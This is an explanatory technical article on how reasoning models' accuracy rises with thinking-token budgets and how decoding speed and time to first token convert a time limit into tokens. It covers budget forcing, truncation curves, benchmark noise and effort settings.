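# Reasoning under a time limit: how accuracy grows with thinking time and what decoding speed adds

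## How are thinking tokens, seconds and decoding speed related?

A large language model generates text in small pieces, called tokens, one after another. A model that writes out its working before it answers usually gets more hard questions right when it is allowed to write more, but writing takes time. If an answer has to arrive within a minute, a faster system can fit in more working. Speed may therefore affect how often the answer is right.

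### Tokens and the chain of thought

A language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It starts from the question's tokens, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so in ordinary generation the model has to produce them one after another.

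A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer, and the tokens in it are thinking tokens. Early chains were a few lines long, but models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write much longer ones. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how models use these longer chains to recheck steps, back out of failed approaches and try others. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

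*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing out intermediate steps helps a model by allowing more serial computation. The benefit does not seem to come only from useful information in the steps, because the paper points out that accuracy also rises with the bare instruction "let's think step by step" and with worked examples that contain wrong steps. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many operations at once but must wait for the layer below, so the depth of the stack limits how many operations can build on one another. Writing a token and reading it back starts a new pass through the stack from where the last one ended. With T intermediate tokens, the number of possible serial steps rises to about T.

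Li and colleagues prove a version of this. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input. With T steps of chain of thought, and internal vectors that grow slowly with the input, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on four tasks. A shallow model managed modular addition, which splits easily into parallel parts. The other three tasks (composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit) seem to require a series of steps that each depend on the previous result. On these tasks, models without a chain of thought needed great depth or failed, while fairly shallow models with one succeeded.

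The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as a kind of memory that the model carries forward. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that updates its state with every symbol it reads. Steps that grow only with the logarithm of the length add much less power. According to the review *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. These results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They make it plausible that length matters, but they can't be used to predict how many exam points another thousand tokens will add.

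*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two basic ways to use more test-time compute. Sequential scaling makes one chain of thought longer. Parallel scaling generates several chains for the same question and picks an answer from among them. On the serial-computation account, these aren't interchangeable, because ten separate chains of 1,000 tokens contain no run of dependent steps longer than 1,000. But ten such chains running side by side can finish in far less time than one chain of 10,000 tokens, so comparing the two methods by token count may well give a different result from comparing them by elapsed time.

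### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of questions with short, checkable answers.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Value of one question (points) | Largest chance spread of one run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | High-school competition problems | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, multiple choice | 198 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
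| AIME | Harder competition problems | 30 a year | 3.3 | 9.1 |

The last column is the largest standard deviation that random sampling could produce if the model answers each question independently. It assumes the model has a 50% chance of answering every question correctly.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-problem exam for strong high-school students, with two versions each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is easy and guessing rarely works. The median human score is between four and six out of 15, according to Vals AI's *AIME* page, which lists the results of 96 model configurations on the 2024 and 2025 exams.

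The simplest score is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right in one attempt, usually averaged over repeated runs. Majority voting, or self-consistency, takes the most common final answer from several chains. If five chains end in 204, 113, 204, 72 and 204, the answer is 204. Coverage, or pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model gets a question right with probability p, its chance of solving it in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 57% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. Majority voting would probably fail on that question if some wrong answer turned up 30% of the time.

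The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be very large. One model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) has a pass@1 of 27.7% on AIME 2024 and a pass@8 of 56.5%. Benefiting from the higher score would require picking out the correct attempt, and Xia and colleagues note that most tasks have no perfect checker. Pass@k tends to keep rising with more attempts, while majority voting levels off. A user with a deadline receives one answer, so pass@1 and majority voting are the relevant scores here.

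A single run on AIME is a poor measurement, because with 30 problems, one lucky or unlucky answer moves the score by 3.3 points. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the averages of eight runs on AIME 2024 have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which implies about 5.7 points for a single run (2.0 times the square root of 8). *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports a similar spread, below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on its other benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper end is hard to reconcile with the 9.1-point maximum in the table, and may instead be the distance between the best and worst runs.

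Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. If one run has a spread of 5.7 points, the average of ten has a spread of about 1.8, and the difference between two such averages has a spread of about 2.5. So if a model scores three points higher on AIME with a larger token budget (the most thinking tokens it may write on one question), this is weak evidence that the larger budget helped. A fifteen-point gain would be much stronger evidence. More runs also don't add more problems, and Vals AI finds that scores can differ considerably between the 2024 and 2025 exams. Larger problem sets are better for measuring small effects, and *Projected Distillation* (2026) identifies GSM8K as one of the suites on which small differences can be detected.

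When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five different computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. An experiment that changes speed by changing the hardware may therefore show score differences of this size that are unrelated to thinking time.

Current frontier models score close to the maximum on the older test sets. Vals AI stopped running AIME on new releases because scores had saturated, with the leading model at 98.13% in April 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 94.1% on GPQA Diamond for Claude Mythos 5, called the test saturated and planned to drop it. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models don't list the test. Six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it in the results table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, also from September. GSM8K is easier still, and the model directory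 There's An AI For That recommends it only as a smoke test.

A model that already scores 98% can barely improve with more thinking, so curves of accuracy against thinking length on these sets come mostly from small open models, typically with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers can also run these models on their own machines and stop them at any token, which is one form of budget forcing. The curves may have a different shape for frontier models on problems that are hard for them.

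### From seconds to tokens

A response has two phases. At first nothing comes out: the request may wait for a free machine, and then the model reads the prompt. Reading is fast per token, because the whole prompt is there from the start and the hardware can process many of its tokens together. The delay up to the first generated token is the time to first token, written t0 here. (Some services quote the delay until the first *visible* word of the answer, which for a reasoning model can include all of the thinking. Here t0 ends at the first token of any kind.)

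Then generation begins, at r tokens per second. This r is the per-stream speed, the rate for one chain of thought, as opposed to the total that a server produces for everybody using it. If the time budget is T seconds and T is longer than t0, the number of tokens that fit is

n = r(T − t0).

With a budget of 60 seconds and a t0 of 2 seconds, 58 seconds remain for generation. The last column below uses the rearranged relation, T = t0 + n/r, to give the time needed for 17,740 tokens, the average Vals AI recorded per AIME question for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking switched on.

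| Speed r (tokens per second) | Tokens that fit into 60 s | Time for 17,740 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,160 | 889 s |
| 60 | 3,480 | 298 s |
| 600 | 34,800 | 32 s |

The slowest row is realistic. Wang and colleagues measured 22.7 tokens per second for s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, when it generated a single chain. At that speed, the model generates about 1,300 tokens in a minute, a small fraction of a long chain of thought on a competition problem.

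Doubling r always doubles n. For example, OpenAI's "Fast mode" for GPT-6 Astra runs at up to twice the standard speed for twice the price, which would turn 3,480 tokens into as many as 6,960 if t0 stayed the same. Shortening t0 matters mainly under tight deadlines. Cutting it from 2 seconds to 1 allows a third more tokens when the budget is 5 seconds, but less than 2% more when it is 60.

The relation is a simplification. The n tokens include the final answer, so the budget for thinking is somewhat smaller than n. Speed can also change as a chain gets longer and as the machine gets busier, so it is safest to read r as the average over the whole response. *ATEST* (2026) found that the cost of one sampled answer on a shared graphics processor varied by a factor of up to 4.1 with load, so a speed measured on an idle machine may be a bad guide to the same machine at a busy hour. The formula also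 assumes that the model spends its time generating text. This is true of ordinary reasoning questions, where, according to *Timely Machine* (2026), test time is equivalent to generation time. It isn't true when the model has to wait for other programs, and in that paper's machine-learning tasks tool execution takes up most of the time.

In the Vals AI records, Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking averaged 1,310 tokens and 17.44 seconds per AIME question and got 76.88% right. With thinking, it averaged 17,740 tokens and 3 minutes 32 seconds and got 95.42% right. Dividing tokens by seconds gives about 75 and 84 tokens per second, so the speed hardly changed and nearly all of the extra time went into generating more tokens. GLM 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B scored almost the same (92.71% and 92.60%) and used similar numbers of tokens (16,750 and 17,750), but GLM 4.6 took 11 minutes 40 seconds per question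 and GPT OSS 120B took 2 minutes 37 seconds. Under a three-minute limit, GLM 4.6 would probably not have finished most of its answers.

The relation above gives the number of tokens a model can generate by the deadline, which depends on the hardware, the software and the load. The accuracy the model reaches with those tokens depends on the model and the question. If f(n) is the model's accuracy with n tokens, its accuracy at the deadline is f(r(T − t0)). A faster system generates more tokens by the deadline, and the resulting gain in accuracy depends on how steeply f is still rising at that point.

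## How is accuracy at a fixed budget measured by cutting the reasoning short?

To measure f(n), the accuracy a model reaches with n tokens, the experimenter has to put the same n-token limit on every question and count how many the model gets right. Sorting a model's ordinary answers by length would make longer thinking look harmful, because models usually write more on harder questions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares 25 models, wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones, and GPT-5's were 1.86 times as long, even though the comparison leaves out answers that ran into the length limit.

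### Budget forcing

A common way to do this is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025). Reasoning models write a special marker between their thinking and their answer, and budget forcing makes use of it:

1. The program that runs the model counts the thinking tokens as they appear.
2. If the model writes the end-of-thinking marker before the limit, the program does nothing and the model goes on to its answer.
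3. If the count reaches the limit first, the program appends the marker itself, and may add the words "Final Answer:".
4. The model continues from this text, which now looks like finished reasoning, and usually gives its current best answer. The program reads and grades it.

Repeating this with different limits gives one point on the curve per limit. The program can also lengthen a chain by blocking the marker and appending "Wait", which has mixed effects on accuracy.

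Muennighoff and colleagues tested budget forcing on s1-32B, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that they had trained for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. Budget forcing raised its score from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500, and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%, 85.5% and 73.3% on the same tests. The paper's claim of beating o1-preview "by up to 27%" refers to the relative difference on AIME, where the gap is 12 percentage points.

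The gain on AIME is two more problems out of 30, which is well within the noise of a single run, and it came from lengthening the reasoning chains. An upper limit of around 30,000 tokens on its own left the AIME score at 50.0%, though it raised the GPQA Diamond score by a point because a model stuck in a loop could still give a best guess. The more useful result for work on deadlines is that, at lower limits, accuracy rose steadily as the limit increased.

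The paper defines three metrics to compare budget forcing with other ways of controlling length. Let A be a set of N evaluations of one model on one benchmark. Each evaluation is labelled with a, the number of thinking tokens it used, and f(a) is its accuracy.

- Control = (1/N) Σ 1[m ≤ a ≤ M]. This is the share of evaluations whose length lies between the chosen minimum m and maximum M. (The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.)
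- Scaling = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a), summed over all pairs with b > a. This is the average slope between two points on the curve.
- Performance = max f(a), the best accuracy at any length.

Suppose a model scores 20%, 30% and 40% with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The slopes between each pair of runs are 10, 6.7 and 5 points per thousand tokens, so scaling, which is their average, is 7.2. If a fourth run with 8,000 tokens also scores 40%, scaling drops to 4.4, although the model hasn't changed. Scaling therefore depends on which lengths the experimenter picks, and it is only meaningful for comparing methods over similar ranges.

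These are the results for s1-32B on AIME 2024:

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Token limit in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Limit on reasoning steps in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Limit on steps in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% |
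| Instruction to think for a short or a long time | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Rejection sampling by length | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

Budget forcing has perfect control, which is almost guaranteed because the program does the counting. The highest scaling figure, 25, comes from only two evaluations, while the others come from five. With 30 problems, the difference between 36.7% and 40.0% is one question, but the gap between positive and negative slopes is probably real.

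### When the marker doesn't stop the reasoning

Inserting the marker doesn't always stop the model's reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it into the chains of four open models, mostly at points picked by two early-stopping methods, and counted how often the model kept reasoning and later wrote a second marker. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in fewer than 3% of answers for Qwen3-14B and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rate was 16% or 28% for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, depending on the stopping method, and 34% or 23% for QwQ-32B.

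When the 14-billion-parameter distilled model ended its thinking by itself on MATH-500, a second marker never appeared. When the thinking was cut short, a second marker became more frequent as the cut removed more of the chain, reaching about 40% when at least nine tenths was removed. On AIME, with one of the stopping methods, the median answer with a second marker contained 4,674 tokens of further reasoning, which would take 78 seconds at 60 tokens per second. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) found a related problem with SmolLM3-3B, a small open model that started a new turn after the forced end in 4,384 of 7,216 calls.

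A limit on thinking tokens therefore doesn't enforce a time budget on its own. The experimenter also has to limit the answer's length and count its tokens.

### Other ways to vary the length

The simplest alternative is a hard cut-off, which stops generation at the limit and counts an unfinished answer as wrong. Its accuracy curve can't lie above the budget-forcing curve for the same chains (if the answers themselves fit), because some of the chains it counts as wrong would give a right answer if forced. A hard cut-off is the right rule for a system that shows nothing until the model has finished.

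The choice of token limit can also reverse a comparison. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) reports a model's results on 64 tasks at low and high reasoning effort, under limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens. High effort was ahead at 1,024 tokens (75.0% to 54.7%), behind at 2,048 (81.3% to 96.9%), and ahead again by one task at 8,192. Every high-effort failure up to 4,096 tokens was an answer cut off by the limit, and every high-effort answer that finished was correct.

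Asking for a certain length in the prompt gives much weaker control. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, s1-32B couldn't reliably count tokens, even after training to do so. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total number of tokens hardly changed. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) reports similarly weak control with Qwen3-14B. Raising the announced limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median chain on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Announcing a limit did shorten chains by 12–17% compared with announcing none.

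Announcing the limit can still affect accuracy. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, kept the enforced limit fixed and changed only the limit announced in the prompt. Announcing 128 tokens instead of 2,048 changed accuracy on Thai mathematics problems by 5.1 points. The accuracy curve therefore depends somewhat on whether the prompt announces the limit.

Commercial models often come with effort settings such as low, medium and high, and for closed models these may be the only control on offer. Their effects vary a lot. *CaveBench* (2026), a set of 200 questions on physical reasoning, gives these averages for the models' first answers:

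| Model | Effort | Thinking tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 3,287 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 5,773 | 6.0% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy plotted against length across the effort settings forms a plausible curve. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, going from medium to high added only 9% more tokens and lowered accuracy by 14.5 points, so the high setting seems to change something other than length. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the effort setting smoothly controls both length and accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks. But in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models' reasoning chains on arithmetic problems were nearly the same length at every setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*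 (2026) also points out that the setting names mean different things for different models.

An effort setting also controls only the average length at best. Under a deadline the longest chains matter most, and some could run to 20,000 tokens even if the average is 3,287.

Rejection sampling, the last row of the s1 table, generates complete answers until one is short enough, so it never cuts a chain. On AIME, its accuracy fell as the limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that short chains tend to be those in which the model took the right approach from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. In one problem they inspected, the answer that fitted into 4,000 tokens went straight to the correct method, while the one sampled with a limit of 8,000 backtracked a lot and was wrong.

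So a tight limit selects lucky attempts, and the curve is a poor measure of what the model can do in a given time. It also omits the compute spent on discarded attempts. At the tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, s1-32B needed an average of 655 tries per sample.

### Finished chains and cut chains

Accuracy under a limit depends on how many chains finish and on what happens to the rest. Let L be the length a chain would have without any limit, and let F(b) be the share of chains with L ≤ b, which are those that finish within a budget of b tokens. Every chain either finishes or doesn't, so by the law of total probability

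accuracy at b = F(b) × (accuracy of finished chains) + (1 − F(b)) × (accuracy of cut chains).

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, apply this to Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the chains finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The limit cut off the rest, and 31.8% of those were right. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which matches the score they measured.

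Nie and colleagues got the 31.8% without forcing an answer. They set a single limit on reasoning and answer together, then searched the cut text for a boxed result, a phrase announcing a final answer or, failing both, the last number. If they had marked all cut chains wrong, the score would have been 37.0%. The same model with the same limit can thus score 37% or 57% depending on the grading rule, and budget forcing would probably give a third figure.

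Low scores under tight limits may be due more to long chains than to weak reasoning. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% because only 0.7% of its chains finished. When the models answered directly, without a chain of thought, under the same limit, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with an average of 152 tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5%.

The formula can also be used to find when thinking matches the accuracy of answering directly. If accuracy stayed at 99.0% for finished chains and 31.8% for cut chains, thinking would match the direct mode's 93.1% once F(b) reached (93.1 − 31.8)/(99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. In the experiment, the two modes were level at a limit of 2,048 tokens. On the harder MATH-500, thinking was still behind at that limit, with 54.8% accuracy against 68.4% for the direct mode.

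Both accuracies change with the budget, though, so this is only a rough guide. The chains that finish within 512 tokens mostly belong to easy questions, so their 99.0% accuracy isn't what the model would score on all of GSM8K with unlimited time. As the limit rises, harder questions join the finished group and the cut group shrinks to the hardest ones. Carlon and colleagues make a similar point about long runs. Only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA Diamond were still going after 8,192 tokens, so accuracy among those is weak evidence of accuracy on the whole benchmark. Nie and colleagues found that pilot runs on 50 random GSM8K questions predicted the full curve with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

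Unfinished answers can lower measured accuracy even when the token limit is large. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 100.0% accuracy among finished answers on the original prompts with a budget of 24,000 tokens, but 87.0% over all prompts. If unfinished answers counted as wrong, 13% of the reasoning chains must have run out of tokens.

Under this formula, accuracy can rise without better reasoning if more chains finish or if more of the cut chains yield correct answers. Nie and colleagues tested the second option by passing each cut chain to a separate answering step with its own small budget. Both systems in the comparison first tried to answer directly and used thinking only on questions where the direct attempt didn't finish. On MATH-500, the separate step raised accuracy by 12.2 points with a thinking limit of 2,048 tokens, which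 cut 91% of the chains, and by 2.2 points with a limit of 4,096, which cut 55%.

Xu and Chen tried a thinking budget built into vLLM, a program for running language models. The model got 512 tokens for thinking and up to 1,500 more for its answer, instead of 512 for both together. For Intern-S1-mini on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the share of calls that ran out of tokens fell from 91.5% to about 27%. Some of this drop comes from the larger total allowance.

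### Solving a problem and finishing the answer

A forced answer can show whether a model fails because it hasn't solved the problem or because it never stops thinking. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) use forced answers to study models whose weights have been compressed to about two or three bits each. They ran several versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 and forced an answer after 1,000 to 16,000 thinking tokens. For comparison, they let the same versions run for up to 32,000 tokens without forcing and counted an answer only if the model had ended its reasoning on its own.

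| Token limit | Uncompressed (3.44 GB) | ThinkBit, recalibrated (0.52 GB) | Q2_K, a published compressed file (0.78 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, forced | 74.2% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| 2,000, forced | 77.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| 4,000, forced | 82.4% | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| 8,000, forced | 86.0% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
| 16,000, forced | 90.0% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| 32,000, not forced | 90.2% | 39.0% | 27.8% |

The Q2_K version scored 41.4% when forced to answer at 16,000 tokens and 27.8% without forcing at 32,000, a net loss of 68 problems despite twice the budget. It could evidently answer those problems correctly when forced to, but otherwise kept writing. Its forced score hardly changed between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, so the extra thinking didn't help.

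The smaller ThinkBit version leads Q2_K by 11.2 points without forcing, but the two are about equal at every budget when an answer is forced, so the lead comes from finishing more often. For a system that forces an answer at a deadline, accuracy is no reason to prefer either one.

The size of the gap also depends on how the model picks its tokens. In these runs it always took the most probable one. When Sukthanker and Cameron instead sampled tokens at random by probability, with some restrictions, Q2_K ended 56.0% of its chains and got 74.7% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 41.9% without any forcing. That is about the same as the forced scores in the table. Always taking the most probable token probably makes the compressed model more likely to get stuck in a loop.

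### Does a truncation curve show that thinking helps?

Muennighoff and colleagues presented their rising curve as a reproduction of the scaling that OpenAI had shown for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, objects that most of the rise comes from cutting the model short. Compared with unrestricted reasoning, lower limits force the model to answer more questions before it has finished reasoning, so accuracy falls. When accuracy is plotted against the limit, the same results look like a model that improves with more thinking.

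Wu tested this on AIME 2024 with s1 and three other models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had no training on long chains of thought. Wu set each model's highest limit at a length it exceeded in fewer than 10% of cases, which was 8,000 tokens for s1 and 1,024 for the two Qwen models. Wu then lowered the limit, mostly by halving it. Accuracy rose with the limit for all four models, so the pattern doesn't require training on long reasoning. It doesn't require good reasoning either, since it held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored poorly even at its highest limit.

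The two Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. But s1 sometimes still answered correctly with only a third of its original output, probably because long chains often reach the answer early and then repeat or recheck it.

Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which became more accurate as it learned to write longer chains during reinforcement learning. A limit can only lower a model's normal accuracy, except when it stops the occasional chain that would otherwise never end.

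The experiment used only 30 problems and one run per limit. The forcing also differed from s1's. A hint at the end of the text didn't stop the other models, so Wu changed their instructions to demand an immediate answer, and dropped one model, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, because it kept reasoning anyway. But the main argument doesn't depend much on these details, because if problems need solutions of different lengths, lowering the limit has to lower the score.

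Wu is right that the curve isn't evidence that a model has learned to use extra thinking well, even if the slope is steep. But truncated accuracy is the right measure for a deadline, because the model starts reasoning as it normally would and the user gets whatever answer it can give when time runs out. The user gets the same answer whether a designer describes a longer limit as scaling up or as cutting less.

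The criticism does imply that faster decoding stops improving accuracy once nearly all chains finish, though answers still arrive sooner. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rarely used more than 1,024 tokens, which take 17 seconds at 60 tokens per second. With a one-minute deadline, a faster machine would add almost nothing to its score, whereas a model that writes 17,740 tokens per question could still gain a lot.

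### Finishing sooner or reasoning better

If a low effort setting beats a high one at a tight limit, its reasoning may be better at the same number of tokens, or it may just finish sooner. Carlon and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro. They stopped pairs of runs on the same question at the same number of tokens. They generally kept the answer from any run that had already finished. For an unfinished run, they closed the reasoning and checked which answer option the model gave the highest probability.

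They also tested whether this procedure measures what it should. On chains that had finished, the answer it produced matched the model's written answer in at least 98.3% of cases. When they replaced a chain with one from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points, so the answers given when reasoning is cut short depend on the reasoning up to that point.

For the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, finished runs at low or medium effort scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher than high-effort runs stopped at the same length. With a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions on which the lower-effort run had already finished. When both runs were still going, the differences were smaller and favored neither setting consistently. Low effort therefore seems to do better under tight limits mainly because it gives an answer earlier. With enough tokens to finish,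 high effort can be more accurate.

An instruction to be concise and produce a usable answer early had a more mixed effect. With Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro and a limit of 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of runs that finished with a correct answer rose much more, from 18.2% to 31.9%, presumably because the model would have answered many of these questions correctly when stopped even without the instruction. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, so the instruction may have slightly improved the early reasoning. At 2,048 tokens the overall gain was only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

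Faster decoding with the same settings moves a system along its accuracy curve, while changing the effort or prompt moves it to a different curve. If an experiment changes both speed and settings, we can't tell how much of the gain came from speed.

### What a paper has to report

A curve of accuracy against budget is reproducible only if the paper describes the procedure in enough detail to repeat it. Given the differences above, that includes at least the following:

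- What the limit covers. It may apply to thinking alone or to thinking and answer together, and a separate answer limit needs its own figure. The paper should also give the number of tokens actually generated, including any reasoning that continues after the forced end.
- What happens at the limit. The paper should give the exact text that the program appends, any change to the instructions, and the rule for extracting an answer. It should say how it grades a response with no answer.
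- What the model was told. Goyal and Ray's result shows that an announced limit can change accuracy even when the enforced one stays the same.
- How many chains finish at each limit, with separate accuracies for finished and cut chains. Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting correct completion before the deadline separately from the answer obtained by stopping a run. They also ask for the differences among unfinished runs and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.
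- Several limits, including one that nearly all chains fit into. Goyal and Ray compared two ways of handling mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili, solving them in the original language or translating them first. The measured gap between the two changed by up to 57 points across budgets.
- The tokenizer, which is the component that splits text into tokens. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) warns that providers count thinking tokens differently, so 2,000 tokens from one company's model may not be comparable with 2,000 from another's.
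- The sampling settings, the number of runs per question, and the software with its version. Xu and Chen cite a bug in vLLM, fixed in May 2026, that made the program silently ignore the thinking budget. A plot of the actual chain lengths would have revealed it.

To convert the curve from tokens to seconds, a reader also needs the time to first token and the per-stream decoding speed, measured on the same hardware and under the same load as the accuracy runs.

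## How fast does accuracy rise with thinking length, and where does it level off?

Accuracy usually climbs steeply over the first stretch of thinking, then gains a similar number of points each time the length doubles, and finally levels off. The middle part is easiest to see on a logarithmic axis, where 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens are equally far apart. A curve that gains b points per doubling is a straight line on such an axis,

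f(n) = a + b log₂ n,

and researchers call the relationship log-linear. It still involves diminishing returns for each token. If b is 5, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens buys five points for 1,000 tokens, while going from 16,000 to 32,000 buys the same five points for 16,000.

### From o1 to current frontier models

The best-known curve of this kind is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 post that introduced o1. It shows o1's pass@1 on AIME rising fairly steadily with test-time compute, which is plotted on a logarithmic axis. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, described the plot as log-linear in *OpenAI o1 Results* and mentioned that many people were asking how far the trend would go. It also reported that o1 took 70 hours on 400 tasks that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

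The leading models now score too close to 100% on AIME for it to show how accuracy rises with thinking length, but they can still improve on harder tests. The table below compares current models at different effort settings. The figures for the two Claude models come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, whose Intelligence Index combines ten evaluations. Those for GPT-6.1 Sol come from *CaveBench*, and *Exstill* (2026) quotes the developers' figures for the other two models. The last column shows the points gained per doubling of tokens, which is the total gain divided by log₂ of the ratio between the token counts.

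| Model and test | Effort | Tokens per task | Score | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Intelligence Index | Low to high | 15,000 to 46,000 | 39 to 48 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, Intelligence Index | High to max | 46,000 to 73,000 | 48 to 51 | 4.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | Low to high | 22,000 to 38,000 | 47 to 51 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | High to max | 38,000 to 78,000 | 51 to 53 | 1.9 |
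| GPT-6.1 Sol, CaveBench | Low to medium | 472 to 1,218 | 59.5% to 67.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, CaveBench | Medium to high | 1,218 to 3,287 | 67.0% to 73.0% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, eight reasoning tests | 25 to 100 | about 2.5 times as many | 67.1% to 76.3% | 7.0 |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai's coding test | High to max | 50,000 to 75,000 | 31.4% to 34.5% | 5.3 |

Most of the slopes lie between 4 and 7 points per doubling, and they tend to shrink toward the top settings. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only two points when its output doubled from 38,000 to 78,000 tokens per task. These slopes are rough. Artificial Analysis rounds its scores to whole points, which alone could shift the Claude slopes by up to 1.5 points per doubling. The index also includes long tasks with tools, so its token counts cover more than thinking. The difference between the two CaveBench slopes is well within the noise of a 200-question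 test. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* points out that a paired comparison is more sensitive here, because every setting is tested on the same questions.

The slope also depends on which tests are used. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1's score rose from 58 to 66 as output tokens increased 11-fold, or about 2.3 points per doubling. The last step, from the "xhigh" setting to "max", added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also reports that, for every model family it covers, the accuracy gained per extra token drops sharply beyond a moderate effort level, and in a few cases accuracy falls.

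Two models can reach the same score with different amounts of text. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 53 at max effort with 27,000 output tokens per task, about a third as many as Fable 5.1 uses to reach the same score. In *PetriBench* (2026), the accuracy gained from extra reasoning also varied a lot between models.

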